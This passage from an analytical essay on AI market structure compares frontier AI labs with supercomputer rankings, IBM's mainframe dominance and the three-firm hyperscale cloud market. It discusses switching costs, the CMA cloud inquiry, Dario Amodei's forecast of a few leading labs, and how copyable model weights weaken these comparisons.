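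| Performance, all owners | 2.5-fold |
| Performance, company-owned | 2.7-fold |
| Performance, publicly owned | 1.9-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |

At the start of 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine that cost $200 million and had about 28,000 AI chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% to 80% over the same period. Public machines kept getting faster, but governments raised their budgets slowly, while companies could justify spending more because their sales were growing.

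The country shares are less certain. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset in March 2025 and China had 15%. China's share had seemed to reach 40% in early 2022, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that was real. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies a lot between companies. The shift to private ownership is much more certain, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the shift.

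Growth has sped up since. On Pilz and colleagues' trend, the leading machine would equal 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in June 2026. By late May, Meta's largest site had already reached the equivalent of 760,000, by Epoch AI's estimate. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI now counts whole data centres, even if their buildings aren't networked together.

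In late November, the largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan has about 44,000, or about 3% as many. Chinese companies are also far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000.

The people who compile the TOP500 see the same shift. They attribute the shortage of new entries to hardware going into "AI factories", according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4% in six months.

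Governments have responded with AI projects of their own. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would have around a sixth of Colossus 2's present capacity. A month later, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission to apply the supercomputers of national laboratories and private companies to AI and science. Britain opened Isambard-AI, which has about 5,400 AI chips, in 2025. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. These projects would give academic researchers much better access to computing power, but none would have put a government in first place in November 2026.

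### Could a state buy its way to the AI frontier?

LineShine is good evidence that a determined state can return to the front quickly when its main shortage is hardware. China had the engineers and the software, and it had a machine running about three years after starting development, despite export controls. Its AI labs are in a somewhat similar position, since their public models are only months behind those of the American leaders and they complain mainly about a shortage of chips.

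A three-year delay matters much more in AI, however. If the record for the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in that time. A state that ordered a copy of Colossus 2 today and received it three years later would get a machine with about 3% of the leader's capacity. Electricity shortages may well slow this growth, which would make catching up easier.

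The largest AI systems also cost far more than national supercomputers. At the cost per unit of computing power that Pilz and colleagues project for 2026, the hardware in Colossus 2 would cost about $40 billion, nearly 70 times as much as El Capitan. A large state could afford that once, but it would have more trouble paying again every year or two, because a national supercomputer has few paying customers to fund its successor. In 2009, a Japanese budget panel nearly halted construction of the K computer, and one lawmaker asked what was wrong with being second. The leading AI labs also have to persuade investors, but they have revenue to show them.

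A state with enough hardware would still need a good model. The fastest machine wins at Linpack because the problem and the method are known, but training also depends on data, research and many choices about method. SpaceX, for example, owns the largest AI data centre in the world but isn't among the three leaders. Anthropic tops the Intelligence Index using computing power that it largely rents, some of it from SpaceX.

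## IBM's mainframes: dominance inside one kind of computing

IBM sold most of the world's large business computers for about thirty years, but its machines often weren't the fastest. In 1964 the fastest computer was the CDC 6600 from Control Data, a seven-year-old company. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, had complained in a memo that the laboratory that developed it had just 34 people, "including the janitor". In 1965 IBM still had about 65% of the computer market. Journalists called its main competitors "the seven dwarfs", and the largest of them, Sperry Rand, had 12%.

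Most of IBM's strength was in mainframes, the large machines that banks, airlines and governments use to keep records and process transactions. None of its mainframe rivals, known as the "seven dwarfs", ever took that business away. The companies that eventually hurt IBM most began by selling other kinds of computers to other customers.

### One family of machines

Until the mid-1960s, IBM sold several lines of computers that couldn't run each other's programs. A customer that outgrew its machine had to rewrite its software even if it stayed with IBM, so it might as well consider a rival. In December 1963, Honeywell announced a computer that came with a program called Liberator, which converted software written for IBM's popular 1401. The computer quickly won orders from IBM's customers.

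In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. IBM spent about $5 billion on it over four years (roughly $50 billion today), when the company's annual revenue was about $3 billion. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012), Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson report that the managers of all IBM's existing computer lines opposed it. System/360 earned more than any other line of computers for over two decades.

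A rival would have had to match more than IBM's machines. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) notes that IBM also invested heavily in components, service and support, and built a management structure to coordinate them. Its sales force strongly influenced which laboratory projects reached the market. IBM was rarely first with a new technology, but it was very good at turning other people's inventions into products that large organisations trusted.

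### What it cost to leave IBM

A **switching cost** is what a customer has to spend to change suppliers. To use invented numbers, suppose a company pays IBM $1 million a year for a computer, and rewriting its programs for another make would cost $2 million. A rival that charges 20% less would save the company $200,000 a year, so the move would take ten years to pay for itself, and the machine would be obsolete by then.

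RCA tried to get around this with a family of computers that used the same instructions as System/360 for ordinary programs. But they had a different operating system (the software that manages the machine and its programs), so customers still had conversion work to do. RCA left the computer business in 1971 and wrote off nearly $500 million. General Electric had sold its own computer business to Honeywell the year before.

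Gene Amdahl, the chief designer of System/360, left IBM in 1970 and started a company whose computers could run IBM's own operating system. In the example above, a customer of Amdahl's would save $200,000 in the first year because it would not have to rewrite its software. The company delivered its first machine in 1975, and the Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi also built compatible mainframes.

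These machines forced IBM to compete on price, but their makers had to follow whenever IBM changed its design. Amdahl and Hitachi gave up around 2000, when IBM moved to a new design that would have been expensive to match.

### Computers for people IBM didn't serve

| Kind of computer | First customers | Early leaders | A major IBM response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minicomputer (1960s) | Laboratories and engineers | Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) | 4300 series, 1979 |
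| Personal computer (1970s) | Hobbyists and gamers | Apple, Tandy, Commodore | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Workstation (1980s) | Engineers and designers | Apollo, Sun | RS/6000, 1990 |

DEC's PDP-8 minicomputer cost $18,000 in 1965, far less than a typical mainframe. DEC's customers were technical people who could write their own software and had little need for IBM's salespeople. As minicomputers improved, many people at IBM correctly predicted that DEC would start selling to IBM's corporate customers.

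IBM's response, the 4300, was a compromise. The mainframe division insisted that it use some existing mainframe technology, while the machine's designers gave up full compatibility to include newer features. IBM priced it below its mainframes but above DEC's machines. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, most users preferred competitors' machines, and many IBM managers concluded that the company's decision process had spoiled the product.

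IBM saw no reason to care about personal computers until about 1979, when companies began buying them for spreadsheets and word processing. In 1980 it set up a separate division in Boca Raton, Florida, that reported directly to the chief executive and could ignore IBM's usual procedures. The division was in a hurry because another company might soon set the standard for office PCs, so it bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, and published enough technical detail for outsiders to make software and add-on parts.

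The IBM PC went on sale in 1981, starting at $1,565. IBM's revenue that year was $29 billion and Microsoft's was $16 million, but Microsoft kept the right to sell its operating system to other computer makers. That hardly seemed to matter at first, as IBM's PC division grew into a $4 billion business that would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

Rivals could buy nearly all the same parts as IBM. The main exception was a small built-in program, copyrighted by IBM, that connected the operating system to the hardware. Engineers at Compaq wrote a substitute without copying IBM's code, and Compaq sold $111 million of computers in 1983, its first full year of sales. Many other makers of "clones" followed. In 1986 Compaq launched a PC with Intel's new 386 processor months before IBM did. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with the PS/2, which had a new internal design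 that other makers would have to license, but most stayed with the old one.

Competition among clone makers sped up progress. Copeland's *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption* compares them with Apple, which had no clones to compete with. The clone makers adopted new technology more often, replaced their products sooner and cut prices faster.

IBM lost $2.8 billion in 1991, $5 billion in 1992 and $8.1 billion in 1993, much of it from the cost of closing factories and cutting jobs. Its mainframe revenue fell from about $13 billion in 1990 to about $7 billion in 1993. Bresnahan and colleagues point out that the threat to mainframes came much more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from the PC, which people often blame, and that it came about a decade after IBM decided to enter the PC market. Companies moved work off the mainframe by connecting cheap PCs to minicomputers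 and workstations.

### Competition between platforms

Bresnahan and Greenstein studied thirty years of the computer industry and concluded that the important competition is between platforms, not firms. A **platform** is a set of standard components that buyers and sellers build around, such as System/360 and the software written for it.

Concentration tends to last within an established platform. The leader has spent heavily on improving it, much as in Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs, and customers have spent heavily on software that works only there. A newcomer that competes directly has to overcome both advantages. Bresnahan and Greenstein call the alternative **indirect entry**, in which a young platform starts with new customers who have not invested in software for the older one. Revenue from these customers pays for improvements, and the young platform eventually becomes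 good enough to take customers from the older one.

This explains why RCA failed where DEC succeeded, even though RCA was a much bigger company in the 1960s. It also suggests that forecasters who watch only the leader's direct rivals will miss the main threat. But computing has had too few changes of platform to say how often they happen. They were also slow, with minicomputers and PCs each taking around 15 to 20 years from their first customers to seriously harm the mainframe business.

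The PC also changed how the industry divided its work. IBM made its own mainframe processors, computers and operating systems, and sold and serviced them itself. In PCs, different companies did each of these jobs. This made it much easier to start a computer company, because a newcomer like Compaq didn't need to design a processor or an operating system. Dozens of companies competed to assemble PCs for thin profits, but Intel dominated processors and Microsoft dominated operating systems.

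### Why IBM struggled to run both businesses

Bresnahan and colleagues blame IBM's problems on diseconomies of scope, meaning that one company does two things worse than two separate companies would. They reject the idea that IBM's managers were simply complacent, because the company saw the PC coming, invested in it and built a successful one. They also argue that fear of losing mainframe sales wasn't the original problem, because in 1980 the PC didn't threaten mainframes.

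The problem begins because a company can give a new division its own factory and staff, but not an entirely separate reputation. Mainframe customers valued IBM for reliability, close consultation and technology that it controlled, while the PC business needed to move quickly and work with anyone's products. At first the PC business benefited from IBM's good name. But as more mainframe customers bought PCs, they began to worry that faults in the PCs meant quality was slipping throughout IBM.

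The two divisions then shared IBM's reputation but wanted to use it differently. Senior managers couldn't write contracts that gave both division heads a reason to do what was best for IBM as a whole, so the divisions fought. The mainframe managers also came to believe PCs built on IBM's own closed standards would help sell mainframes. IBM eventually let the mainframe business control PC strategy, and lost its leadership in setting PC standards. In 2004, it agreed to sell the PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

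Bresnahan and colleagues tell a similar story about Microsoft and the internet in the late 1990s. These two cases are good evidence that a well-run company can fail in this way, but weak evidence about how often it happens, because the researchers chose them knowing how they turned out.

### Did the antitrust case open the market?

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the computer market. It dropped the case in January 1982. Some people give the case much of the credit for the competition that followed.

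The best argument for this view concerns software. Until 1969 IBM included software in the price of its computers, so independent software companies had to compete with software that customers thought of as free. Five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would "unbundle" many programs and charge for them separately. An independent software industry grew quickly in the 1970s. The legal scholar Tim Wu also argues that fear of the government made IBM less aggressive, which may have helped Microsoft keep the rights to its operating system.

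The case explains much less about where IBM's strongest rivals came from. DEC was selling minicomputers before the lawsuit, and hobbyists created the first market for PCs after Intel and others began selling cheap processors. IBM also had good commercial reasons to use outside parts in 1981, because it had little time and because of what had happened to the 4300. IBM tried to make the PC proprietary again in 1987, five years after the case ended, but customers and clone makers defeated the attempt.

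Antitrust probably helped independent software companies start earlier and may have affected who profited from the PC, but minicomputers and PCs would very likely have challenged IBM anyway. IBM kept its lead in mainframes, the market the government had sued over. In court, IBM and the government had disagreed about whether that market should include minicomputers and other equipment, where IBM was weaker. Mainframe customers did have few alternatives, as the government argued, but IBM's economists were right that looking only at mainframes would miss important competitors.

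### Can AI end IBM's hold on mainframes?

IBM still dominates mainframes. Much of the software on them is written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and most of the mainframes that run COBOL are IBM's, according to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*. Rewriting these programs used to take large teams of consultants several years.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, could automate the exploration and analysis that take up most of the work of rewriting old code. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their largest daily drop since October 2000, as Reuters reported in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). If AI makes this work cheap, it removes much of the switching cost that has protected IBM for sixty years. Honeywell's Liberator reduced the same cost on a small scale.

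Soon afterwards, IBM (2026) did report that second-quarter mainframe revenue was 42% lower than a year earlier. Its shares dropped another 25% in one day after it gave an early warning. But IBM said customers had moved their spending because they expected higher prices for memory chips and other AI-related equipment, according to eNCA's *IBM shares plunge 25% as AI spending boom disrupts business*. According to S&P Global's summary (2026), managers described the demand as delayed, not lost. IBM has an interest in that explanation, but later figures give it some support.

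IBM (2026) reported in October that mainframe revenue fell 20% in the third quarter from a year earlier. Sales of transaction-processing software, much of which runs on mainframes, rose 9% after falling 8% in the second quarter. They would probably have kept falling if many customers were leaving. The 20% drop also follows a strong quarter in 2025, because mainframe sales jump whenever IBM launches a new model. CRN Asia's *IBM* put growth in that quarter at 61%, so revenue a year later was about 29% higher than in the same quarter of 2024 (1.61 × 0.80 = 1.29).

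It is too early to rule out a larger effect, since moving a bank's core software can take years. The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 70% of mainframe exit projects started in 2026 will fail to deliver the intended benefits, because companies overestimate what AI tools can do (Davison, 2026, *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*). AI has become better at programming since Gartner made that forecast in June. Companies can also use AI to tidy up their old programs and keep running them on a mainframe.

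### Could a new kind of AI replace today's leaders?

IBM's history suggests that the leading AI labs could lose their position to companies that never match their spending. A new kind of AI might first appeal to people who don't need a frontier model, such as makers of robots or cheap devices, and then improve until it was better at everything else too. Some researchers are pursuing other methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. His company builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves.

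The leaders could respond by adopting the new method. Google had an experimental reasoning model within about three months of OpenAI's first one, and Anthropic had one within six. The leading labs also have more computing power than a newcomer, so they could soon use its method on a larger scale.

But copying the technology may not be enough, since IBM built a very good PC and still lost control of the market. It had much less trouble replacing vacuum tubes with transistors, because it could sell the new machines to the same customers in the same way. Most new training methods are more like the transistor, because a lab can use one to build its next model and sell that model through the service it already has. Today's leaders are in more danger from a change that conflicts with their existing business.

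Google had this problem in 2022. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had a capable chatbot that it hadn't released to the general public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Its reputation for reliable search results was a shared asset of the kind Bresnahan and colleagues describe. Google lost its lead, but it is one of the three leaders again in 2026, so even a serious conflict of this kind needn't be permanent.

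AI labs that fall behind have less protection than IBM had. IBM's customers had spent years writing software that worked only on its machines, so IBM kept earning money from mainframes long after better alternatives existed. But people instruct an AI model in ordinary language, which any other model can also read. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models to processors that run the same instructions with different performance. It also compares the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, to the standard connections that let a computer use equipment from many makers.

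Switching AI models is slightly harder than the comparison with processors suggests. Two compatible processors give the same answer to the same calculation, but two AI models may behave quite differently, so a careful customer has to retest its whole system. Agents that remember a company's past work could also make it harder to leave. Lock-in still seems weak for now. Anthropic made sudden gains among first-time business customers early in 2026, so OpenAI's early lead gave it little protection in the competition for new customers. Those gains don't measure how many existing customers changed labs.

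Weak lock-in makes it easier for a new leader to appear and for an old one to return, so it is better evidence of frequent changes in leadership than of any particular number of leaders.

If models become as interchangeable as PCs, the strongest position in AI may belong to a company in another layer of the industry. It could be a chip designer, as Intel was, or the maker of agent software that customers use every day and that can use any lab's model. The leading labs already sell their own agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so they have a chance to lead in agent software too.

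## Hyperscale cloud computing: three large firms

IBM also tried to lead cloud computing, which replaced much of the computing that companies used to do on their own machines. Amazon began selling cloud services in 2006, and Microsoft, Google and IBM followed in 2008, according to *Appendix E* of a market inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Today Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of the world market, and IBM has about 1%.

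Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that cloud computing is a good example of how the AI industry will turn out. AI labs also rent most of their computers from cloud companies, so the number of cloud companies may directly affect the number of labs.

### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the computers in them over the internet. A shop can rent 20 servers on an ordinary day and 200 during a sale, without buying any. Besides computing power, storage and networking, the large providers sell hundreds of ready-made tools, such as databases, that customers use to build and run their programs. A **hyperscaler** is a cloud provider with a very large number of data centres.

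Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services between July and September 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The market shares below come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
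| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX | | 3% |
| Anthropic | | 2% |
| CoreWeave | | 2% |

The top three firms had 61% of the market in late 2023 and 63% in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The latest figure returns them to their share of three years ago. Google is catching up quickly. Going by Synergy's market shares, it won about a fifth of the past year's growth in spending, as much as Amazon did.

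China's cloud market is largely separate. In 2017, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40 Amazon Still Increases its Share* described the ranking of providers as similar in every region except China. Foreign cloud companies can operate there only through local partners. Alibaba leads the Chinese providers, and Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and three state-owned phone companies each have around 1% of the world market. The leading American AI labs don't sell their models in China, so Chinese labs also have a protected home market.

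Two smaller American companies have grown quickly. Oracle, an old software company, entered the market only in 2016, and its cloud revenue rose 62% in the year to its latest reported quarter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. It is an example of what Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry, because its first big customers wanted large numbers of AI chips and had little use for Amazon's hundreds of other services.

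### Why the market settled at about three

Data centres, networks and servers are expensive, and a company that leaves the business can't recover most of what it spent on them. But high fixed costs alone don't explain why there are still so few large providers. The market has grown 14-fold since 2017, when it was worth $12 billion a quarter. If fixed costs had stayed the same, the formula √(S/F) would now give room for almost four times as many firms. Instead, the leaders kept raising their spending as the market grew, as in Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs. In its *Summary of final decision* (2025), the CMA said that this investment benefits customers but may also deter new rivals.

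Large providers also leave a smaller share of their equipment idle, because their customers are busy at different times. Suppose each customer needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and whoever owns the servers keeps enough to cover two standard deviations above average demand. A company with its own servers would need 160, so 60 would be spare on average. The table shows how many spare servers a cloud would need for every 100 in use on average.

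| Customers sharing the servers | Customers' demand is unrelated | Customers' demand is slightly related (correlation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 19 | 26 |
| 100 | 6 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 19 |

The last column is more realistic if many customers are busy during the same office hours or holidays. In that case, a cloud with 100 customers gets nearly all the benefit of one with 10,000. Pooling therefore gives companies a good reason to rent servers instead of owning them, but it doesn't explain why three providers are so much larger than the rest.

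Engineering skill probably matters more. A large cloud provider has to keep millions of machines running, separate customers from one another and constantly add new services. IBM started at the same time as Google, with more business customers than almost anyone, and still fell far behind. The CMA also found that customers care about the range of services, which makes it harder for a new provider to start with only a few.

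Google's cloud business first reported a profit in 2023, 15 years after it started. Google's advertising business could pay for the earlier losses, much as European governments paid for Airbus's. An independent company would have found it very hard to sustain such losses for so long.

Customers find it difficult to leave a cloud provider. Providers have traditionally charged **egress fees** for moving data out. At a hypothetical 9 cents per gigabyte, a company with a million gigabytes would pay $90,000 to move it all elsewhere. If it instead used two clouds and moved a tenth of that data between them each month, it would pay $9,000 a month. These fees are hardest on small customers and those that store a lot of data.

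Each cloud also has its own databases, controls and login systems, so a customer that moves has to rewrite software and retrain staff. The delay in sending data between clouds can make it impractical to split a program across two of them.

Many large customers also sign committed-spend agreements, promising to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. The CMA decided that these agreements, which could in principle lock out smaller rivals, don't harm competition in their current form, because other providers can match the discounts and still make a profit. It reached a similar conclusion about the free credits that cloud providers give to new customers, though it thought larger credits could cause harm in future. Discounts are therefore a weaker explanation for the small number of firms than investment and the difficulty of switching.

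### What the British inquiry found

The CMA found in its final decision, published in July 2025, that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure in 2024. Google had 5–10%, so only two of the three firms lead that market.

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Using several clouds is more common, especially among large companies, but customers who do so still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider. Market shares can still change because spending is growing fast. Google has gained share mostly by winning new spending, not by taking existing work from Amazon.

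The CMA judged profits by comparing return on capital (a year's profit as a share of the money invested in the business) with the cost of capital (the return investors would expect from a similarly risky investment). In a competitive market, high returns should attract new firms until returns fall to roughly the cost of capital. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns "substantially above" their cost of capital for several years. The CMA didn't calculate a return for Google because Google's cloud business had been profitable for too short a time.

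The CMA noted that if prices were 5% higher than they would be with more competition, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The 5% was an illustration, and the inquiry didn't measure how much customers were overpaying.

Microsoft has an advantage because many companies depend on its other software. For some products, it charged Amazon and Google more to offer the software on their clouds than it charged some of its own cloud customers. This made Amazon and Google less competitive for customers who needed that software. It helps explain Microsoft's success in the cloud, but it hindered the other two leaders as well as newcomers.

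### What regulators have done since

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it set binding rules for their cloud businesses. The CMA's board decided not to prioritise the investigations needed to do so, citing changes the companies had already made, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments instead.

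By October, AWS and Microsoft had stopped charging customers who move their data to another provider, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). They had also connected their data centres directly to rivals' centres, starting with Google's, and begun offering AI tools that help customers move. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds. It plans another review in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation.

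It is too early to know whether customers will switch more often. The CMA was still collecting evidence from developers in late November, and much of its earlier evidence on fees predates the companies' waivers. Even without the fee, customers who switch still have to rewrite software, which may be the bigger obstacle for many of them.

The CMA has been stricter with Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed strategic market status for that business, which would let it examine how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds. It must decide by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

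In June 2026, the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered their clouds to be "gatekeepers", which have to follow stricter competition rules under the EU's Digital Markets Act, as Retail Gazette reported in *EU targets Amazon and Microsoft cloud dominance in 'Big Tech' crackdown* (2026). At most, the British and European actions would make it easier for Google and smaller providers to win customers, and neither would break up a cloud company.

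### Amodei's "three, maybe four"

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to have "three, maybe four" players, as cloud computing does. The interview is Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His argument goes as follows:

- Monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, where each new user makes a service more useful to the others. He didn't expect AI to become a monopoly.
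- Industries with a few firms usually have very high costs of entry. A frontier AI lab, like a cloud, needs a huge amount of money.
- Money isn't enough, because few people have the necessary skill. Somebody who invests $100 billion in a new lab is also betting that its staff can do everything the established labs have learned to do.
- Even a successful newcomer would reduce everyone's profits, including its own. Investors can see this in advance, so they have less reason to pay for one.
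- AI models differ from one another more than clouds do. Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things and have different styles, so labs should be able to avoid competing purely on price.

He concluded that profits would be moderate and mentioned the Cournot equilibrium, in which a few competing firms still charge more than their unit cost.

The point about newcomers can explain why existing firms stay profitable without attracting more competition. Suppose three labs each have annual earnings of $44 billion before a fixed cost of $30 billion, leaving each with a profit of $14 billion. If a fourth lab would reduce earnings to $25 billion each, all four would lose money, so a sensible investor would stay out. With a fixed cost of $20 billion, however, all four would make a profit. Amodei's reasoning therefore supports a small number of labs, but not three in particular. He seems to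 have taken that number from cloud computing and from the AI industry at the time, since Patel also counted three leading firms.

Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing this forecast. Investors will pay more for Anthropic's shares if they expect few competitors and healthy profits, and regulators will worry less if they don't expect a monopoly. But he also has unusually good information about costs, so his interest is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

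Patel objected that the three leading labs were losing money. Amodei answered with a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the same year that the model brings in this revenue, the lab spends $10 billion training the next one, so the company loses $7 billion. He expected the losses to end when training budgets stop growing so quickly, because the world economy can't support threefold growth in computing every year.

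Patel replied that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for perhaps two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. Amodei agreed that labs would have to keep training but thought they could do so at a stable cost. Labs would then make a profit, provided customers keep paying much more for the newest model than for a rival's slightly older one.

### Why AI may be less stable than cloud computing

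The CMA found that differences in clouds' features and interfaces are a major reason customers don't switch, although Amodei described clouds as very similar to one another. Some of the cloud providers' high profits probably come from this difficulty of switching, not only from the cost of building a rival. AI labs are much less protected in this way, because a business can usually change models without moving its data or retraining its staff.

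Cloud providers make it easier to change models. Amazon's Bedrock offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer can try the other lab's model without changing cloud providers. If Amodei is right that the models have different strengths, many customers will use several for different tasks, and a lab could lose business quickly when another catches up in its specialty.

Cloud providers also don't have to replace their main product every few months, as AI labs do. Amazon constantly improves its services, but a customer's five-year-old database still works and earns Amazon revenue. Google could therefore spend 15 years building an unprofitable cloud business, and each new data centre remained useful for years.

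This difference affects the number of AI leaders in two ways. Labs have to keep paying for new research, so it is harder to stay at the frontier with little revenue. But each new generation of models gives a well-funded follower another chance to catch up, whereas a new cloud provider has to win over customers who almost never leave their current one. AI's leading group could stay at around three while its members change much more often than the leading cloud providers have.

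### AI labs as tenants of the cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025, including for research, training and running models for customers. The last column, based mostly on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), shows how much their parent companies owned. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

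| Developer | Used | 90% range | Owned by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | About 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Very little |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | About 2.3 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | About 0.55 in its two main data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain because both companies also use their enormous numbers of chips for jobs such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, and Google rents many to outside customers. Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI or considerably less.

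Ownership is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model today, because a count of owners would make Google look far ahead of every other developer and would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely.

Renting computing power makes it easier to start a lab, because a newcomer doesn't have to build data centres before it has a product. Anthropic began in 2021 and now has the top model on the Intelligence Index. A new cloud company, by contrast, has to build most of what it sells, and Amodei's comparison understates this difference. But renting is still very expensive at the frontier. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

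The labs have also avoided depending on a single cloud provider. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, among others. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana alone had about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates the lab used. OpenAI started with Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Because several providers compete for these contracts, no single one can easily shut a lab down by refusing to renew.

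This arrangement is riskier for the labs that rent computing power when it is scarce. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Unusually, Google and SpaceX rent chips to a lab that competes with their own. They earn a lot from this, and Google also owns part of Anthropic, but they could decide to use the chips for their own models instead.

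The growth of AI is also changing the cloud market. In 2025 the CMA thought AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds, partly because few customers apart from AI developers rented large numbers of AI chips. A year later, spending on cloud services specific to generative AI was growing by 165% a year, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. In the third quarter, Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or disappear. Still, the industry Amodei chose as an example of a stable group is attracting more serious challengers than it has for years.

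### If AI can build AI

Amodei allowed one exception to his forecast. If AI models become able to build new models, that ability could spread throughout the economy, and the leading labs would lose the advantage of their expertise. He thought the same would then happen in most other industries, since anybody could use AI to build almost anything. He expected this only long after AI had reached what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

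Patel suspected that AI might be affected earlier than other industries, because its research depends heavily on raw intelligence and new methods already spread unusually fast. Amodei replied that writing code is only part of AI research and that other parts are moving more slowly. Neither settled how long a lab could keep the best research model to itself. If it could do so for a year or two, the lab's lead might grow before expertise spread.

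Even if expertise became free, a frontier model would still need an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could use most of the world's supply within several years if they keep growing faster than everyone else. A newcomer that used AI to do excellent research would still have to outbid them for chips or persuade a cloud company to set some aside. Amazon, Microsoft and Google might then have more influence over the number of frontier labs than the labs' own researchers would.

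## Why copyable model weights weaken the comparison with physical industries

A trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone with access to the file can copy it in minutes. By contrast, a newcomer that knew everything Amazon knows about cloud computing would still have to build the data centres. In none of the seven industries covered so far could a rival get the leader's main product by copying a file. Those industries may therefore be a poor guide to how many organisations will have advanced AI, though they may still be a good guide to how many can build it.

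### How long it takes to copy a model

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model responds well. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, treats them as a lab's most critical asset because they combine everything that went into training. For GPT-4, that included a reported $78 million and computing that would have taken a single chip thousands of years.

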